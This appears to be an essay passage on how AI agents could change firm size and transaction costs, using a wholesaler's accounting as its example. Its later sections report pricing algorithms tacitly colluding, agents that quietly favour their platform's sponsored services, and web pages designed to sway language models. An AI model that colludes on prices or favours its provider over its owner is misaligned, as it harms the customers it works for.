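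The other reason concerns the range of work a firm can do. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As keeping different capabilities together gets cheaper and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. If the model is right, a long period of small changes would be poor evidence against a large one coming. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power.

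Firms can get larger even as they trade more with each other. *Toward a Unified Transaction Cost Theory of Economic Organization* (Davis, 2003) presents a model in which firms and markets both help people divide labour, so firm size and trade between firms increase together. For example, a vendor that closes the books for 100,000 customers might be huge and still buy half the steps in that process from other companies.

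### What happened when computers made coordination cheaper

Computers and networks provide a partial test of these ideas. Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) predicted that information technology would shift coordination from managers to markets, in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, an early version of a well-known 1987 article. They reasoned that suppliers in a market can share equipment and skills among many buyers, which lowers production costs. But markets have higher coordination costs, because buyers have to compare suppliers and guard against opportunistic ones.

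Cheaper coordination might favour markets. Suppose a firm can make a product for $100 plus $10 of coordination, or buy it for $80 plus $40 of coordination. It makes the product, because that costs $110 instead of $120. If technology halves both coordination costs, buying becomes cheaper, at $100 instead of $105. But this depends on the supplier keeping its advantage in production. If general models also cut that advantage from $20 to $10, buying costs $110 and the firm still makes the product itself for $105.

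Malone and colleagues made an exception for products that are hard to describe or that a supplier has to customise for each buyer. For these, they expected firms to use technology to work more closely with one supplier. Their best example of a shift to markets was air travel. As computerised reservation systems spread, the share of bookings made through travel agents, who could compare airlines, rose from 35% to 70%.

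Thomas Malone, one of the three, later helped test a related idea in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1991). The study found that average firm size tended to fall after investment in information technology, most strongly after two to three years. That delay fits the idea that firms need time to reorganise. The study compared whole industries, and the version published in 1994 used four measures of size, including employees and sales per firm. But an association across industries can't show that the investment caused the change, and headcount is a poor measure of how much a firm does. As Klein and Wieczorek note, WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million monthly users when Facebook bought it in 2014.

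Large companies later gained market share. In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms' share rose from 30% in the 1990s to more than 40% in the 2010s, according to the economics site ProMarket. It gives these figures in an introduction to later work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang on whether technology lets firms "scale without mass", or grow without adding staff and buildings in proportion.

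The retail figures don't refute the 1986 forecast, which was about how goods move between stages of production, not how many firms compete at each stage. A giant retailer can buy everything it sells from independent suppliers, so market coordination and concentration can rise together. The figures do count against the assumption that cheaper transactions would leave an economy of small firms.

Other forecasts about easier search were less accurate. Shahidi and colleagues report that price differences between sellers largely persisted online, although many economists had expected the internet to remove them by making offers easy to compare. Sellers made their products harder to compare, and some made their prices harder to understand. Agents may be better than people at seeing through these tactics, but sellers can also use AI to make prices more confusing.

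*Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, an article from the early years of the web, warned that electronic markets might threaten every intermediary between manufacturer and consumer. Some intermediaries suffered, but Amazon became one of the largest intermediaries in history. Even when searching is easy, people may still need someone to decide which of many results to trust.

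### Agents that search, bargain and buy

Experiments with AI agents suggest that making transactions cheaper won't automatically make them good. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who had AI agents bargain and found "large disparities" in the deals the agents obtained. If the same happens in real markets, cheaper bargaining will help the wholesaler only when its agent bargains about as well as its suppliers' agents.

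Bargaining may also stay expensive because both sides can keep spending to get a better price. Agents don't get bored or impatient, so they can negotiate with many suppliers for months. If an extra dollar of computing gets the wholesaler a price $5 lower, the wholesaler will spend it, and the supplier will spend a dollar to win the $5 back. The price is then where it started, and both are a dollar worse off. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that, for this kind of reason, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes if more computing produces better results.

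Agents that set prices may not compete as hard as buyers hope. Hadfield and Koh describe several experiments in which pricing algorithms, each acting independently, learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated games. Some evidence suggests the same effect at German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017. If agents behave this way, a market with many matching services would save the wholesaler less than the earlier calculation of mark-ups implies, because having two vendors for a step would no longer guarantee a low price.

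Akata and colleagues found that language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Two accounting vendors are in a similar position if both would benefit from a common date format but each would rather keep its own. Protocols help by settling the choice in advance.

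Better search can also make matches worse if the agent slightly misunderstands what its owner wants. In Annie Liang's 2025 model, "AI clones" search an unlimited number of candidates on a person's behalf but represent that person imperfectly. When enough characteristics matter, people in the model do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. The number of characteristics matters because each one is another chance for error. If an agent has a 95% chance of understanding each requirement correctly, it has an 86% chance of getting all three right when there are three, but only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right when there are twenty.

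An agent will therefore probably be good at buying 400 invoice readings at the lowest price and much worse at choosing a firm to advise on selling the business. Malone and colleagues made nearly the same exception in 1986, when they doubted that markets would suit products that are hard to describe.

Even accurate agents can cause congestion by sending too many requests. Suppose 50 wholesalers each ask three of 40 vendors for a quote, so the average vendor receives about four requests. If each wholesaler's agent asks all 40, every vendor receives 50 requests, and most of the extra quotes lead to no sale. Shahidi and colleagues describe this problem in hiring, where AI makes tailored applications easy to write and employers then struggle to find the right person among so many. They expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. Cloudflare, a company that manages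 internet traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents that read their pages, and some transaction costs will probably return as fees like these.

Many of these results come from simplified games and older models, so current agents may bargain much better. None of the experiments had an agent choose between buying a service and doing the work itself, which is the choice that matters most for the wholesaler.

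### An agent that hires services

The wholesaler could let one agent run its accounts all year and hire bounded services for some of the steps. Landlords do something similar with major renovations. *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* explains that they typically sign a single contract covering several trades, because each change can affect the cost of the rest and replacing the contractor midway would duplicate many expenses.

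In September, the agent sends 400 payments to a matching service, which returns 399 matches and sets aside the $1,150 payment. The agent has read the email about the crate, so it records the credit and reports it to the posting service. The matching service doesn't need access to the mailbox or memory of earlier months. The owner gets a specialized service for the ordinary payments without passing information between vendors.

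Whether the agent should hire a service for a step depends on three costs: the agent's cost of doing the step itself (d), its cost of briefing the service and checking the work (k), and the service's own cost of doing the step. The agent should pay at most d − k. If reading a customs form costs a specialist 20 cents, the specialist can cover that cost only if d − k is at least 20 cents.

| | Agent's own cost (d) | Briefing and checking (k) | Most the agent should pay |
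|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70¢ | 40¢ | 30¢ |
| The general model improves | 50¢ | 40¢ | 10¢ |
| Coordination gets cheaper | 70¢ | 10¢ | 60¢ |
| Both | 50¢ | 10¢ | 40¢ |

The specialist loses the work only if the agent improves while coordination stays expensive. This is the same comparison between a and λ, but the agent can make it separately for each step and revise its decision each month. It might read simple forms itself and send only the difficult ones to the specialist.

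An agent that orchestrates services takes over the bookkeeper's coordination work. It still has to choose suppliers, give them the facts they need and notice when their results disagree. If a vendor uses the agent to sell a completed September close for $300, the vendor also takes on the financial risk. Suppose one monthly close in a hundred contains a $5,000 mistake, and the services the agent hired refund only their own small fees. The vendor should then expect to pay an average of about $50 per close for mistakes, a sixth of its price.

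Klein and Wieczorek express this as a marginal cost equal to the cost of computing plus the expected loss from errors. Cheaper chips reduce only the computing cost. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive by selling accountability, with AI doing most of the work and the firm taking responsibility for the result.

The agent also has to act in its owner's interest. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that someone who lets an agent find a deal usually can't tell whether it found the best offer or favoured a sponsored one. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors. A ledger company's own agent would work well with the ledger and need no setup, but it might choose that company's payment service even when another is cheaper.

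Competition may not remove this bias by itself. United Airlines' first reservation system for travel agents sold only United's flights. American Airlines then listed every airline's flights but put its own first, and United copied this approach. Both companies removed the bias only after other airlines and a federal regulator forced them to. They later earned substantial fees from listing their rivals' flights.

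### What could break the arrangement up

An orchestrator that sees every service's work can learn which services it no longer needs. If it drops them one at a time, as in the second row of the customs example, the mixed arrangement becomes a single agent. Services are most likely to remain if they offer something a better model can't supply, such as a licence to sign a tax return, data nobody else has, or a separate check on the agent's work.

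Those services could also become dominant. If only one company can provide the ledger, it can add its own orchestrator and put the wholesaler's at a disadvantage. Klein and Wieczorek worry most about a company that both controls which services get work and accepts liability for them. It could use each role to strengthen the other, since customers who want its guarantee would have to use the services it chooses. The company would then effectively be an integrated supplier.

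Errors in the orchestrator's notes are a more immediate danger. If the orchestrator records the missing $50 as a debt, every service it briefs will start from the same mistake. Their results will agree, which will look like confirmation unless one of the services checks the original invoice and any credit note.

Concentrating access in the orchestrator has a similar drawback. The services can do less damage because they don't hold the log-ins to the bank and the mailbox, but an attacker who takes over the orchestrator gets all those log-ins at once. Sellers will also study how agents choose suppliers, and Shahidi and colleagues note that companies have already started designing web pages to influence language models. Limits that the bank enforces are just as important with an orchestrator as when one agent does all the work.

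The owner can replace a matching service in an afternoon, but replacing the orchestrator is harder because it has work in progress. In mid-September, for example, it is tracking which receipts are late, which credits are in dispute and which supplier has promised to call back. Switching is easiest just after the month closes, when the ledger contains most of what a new agent needs. An owner who wants to be able to switch can have the agent record the rest at the end of every month, in a form another agent can read.
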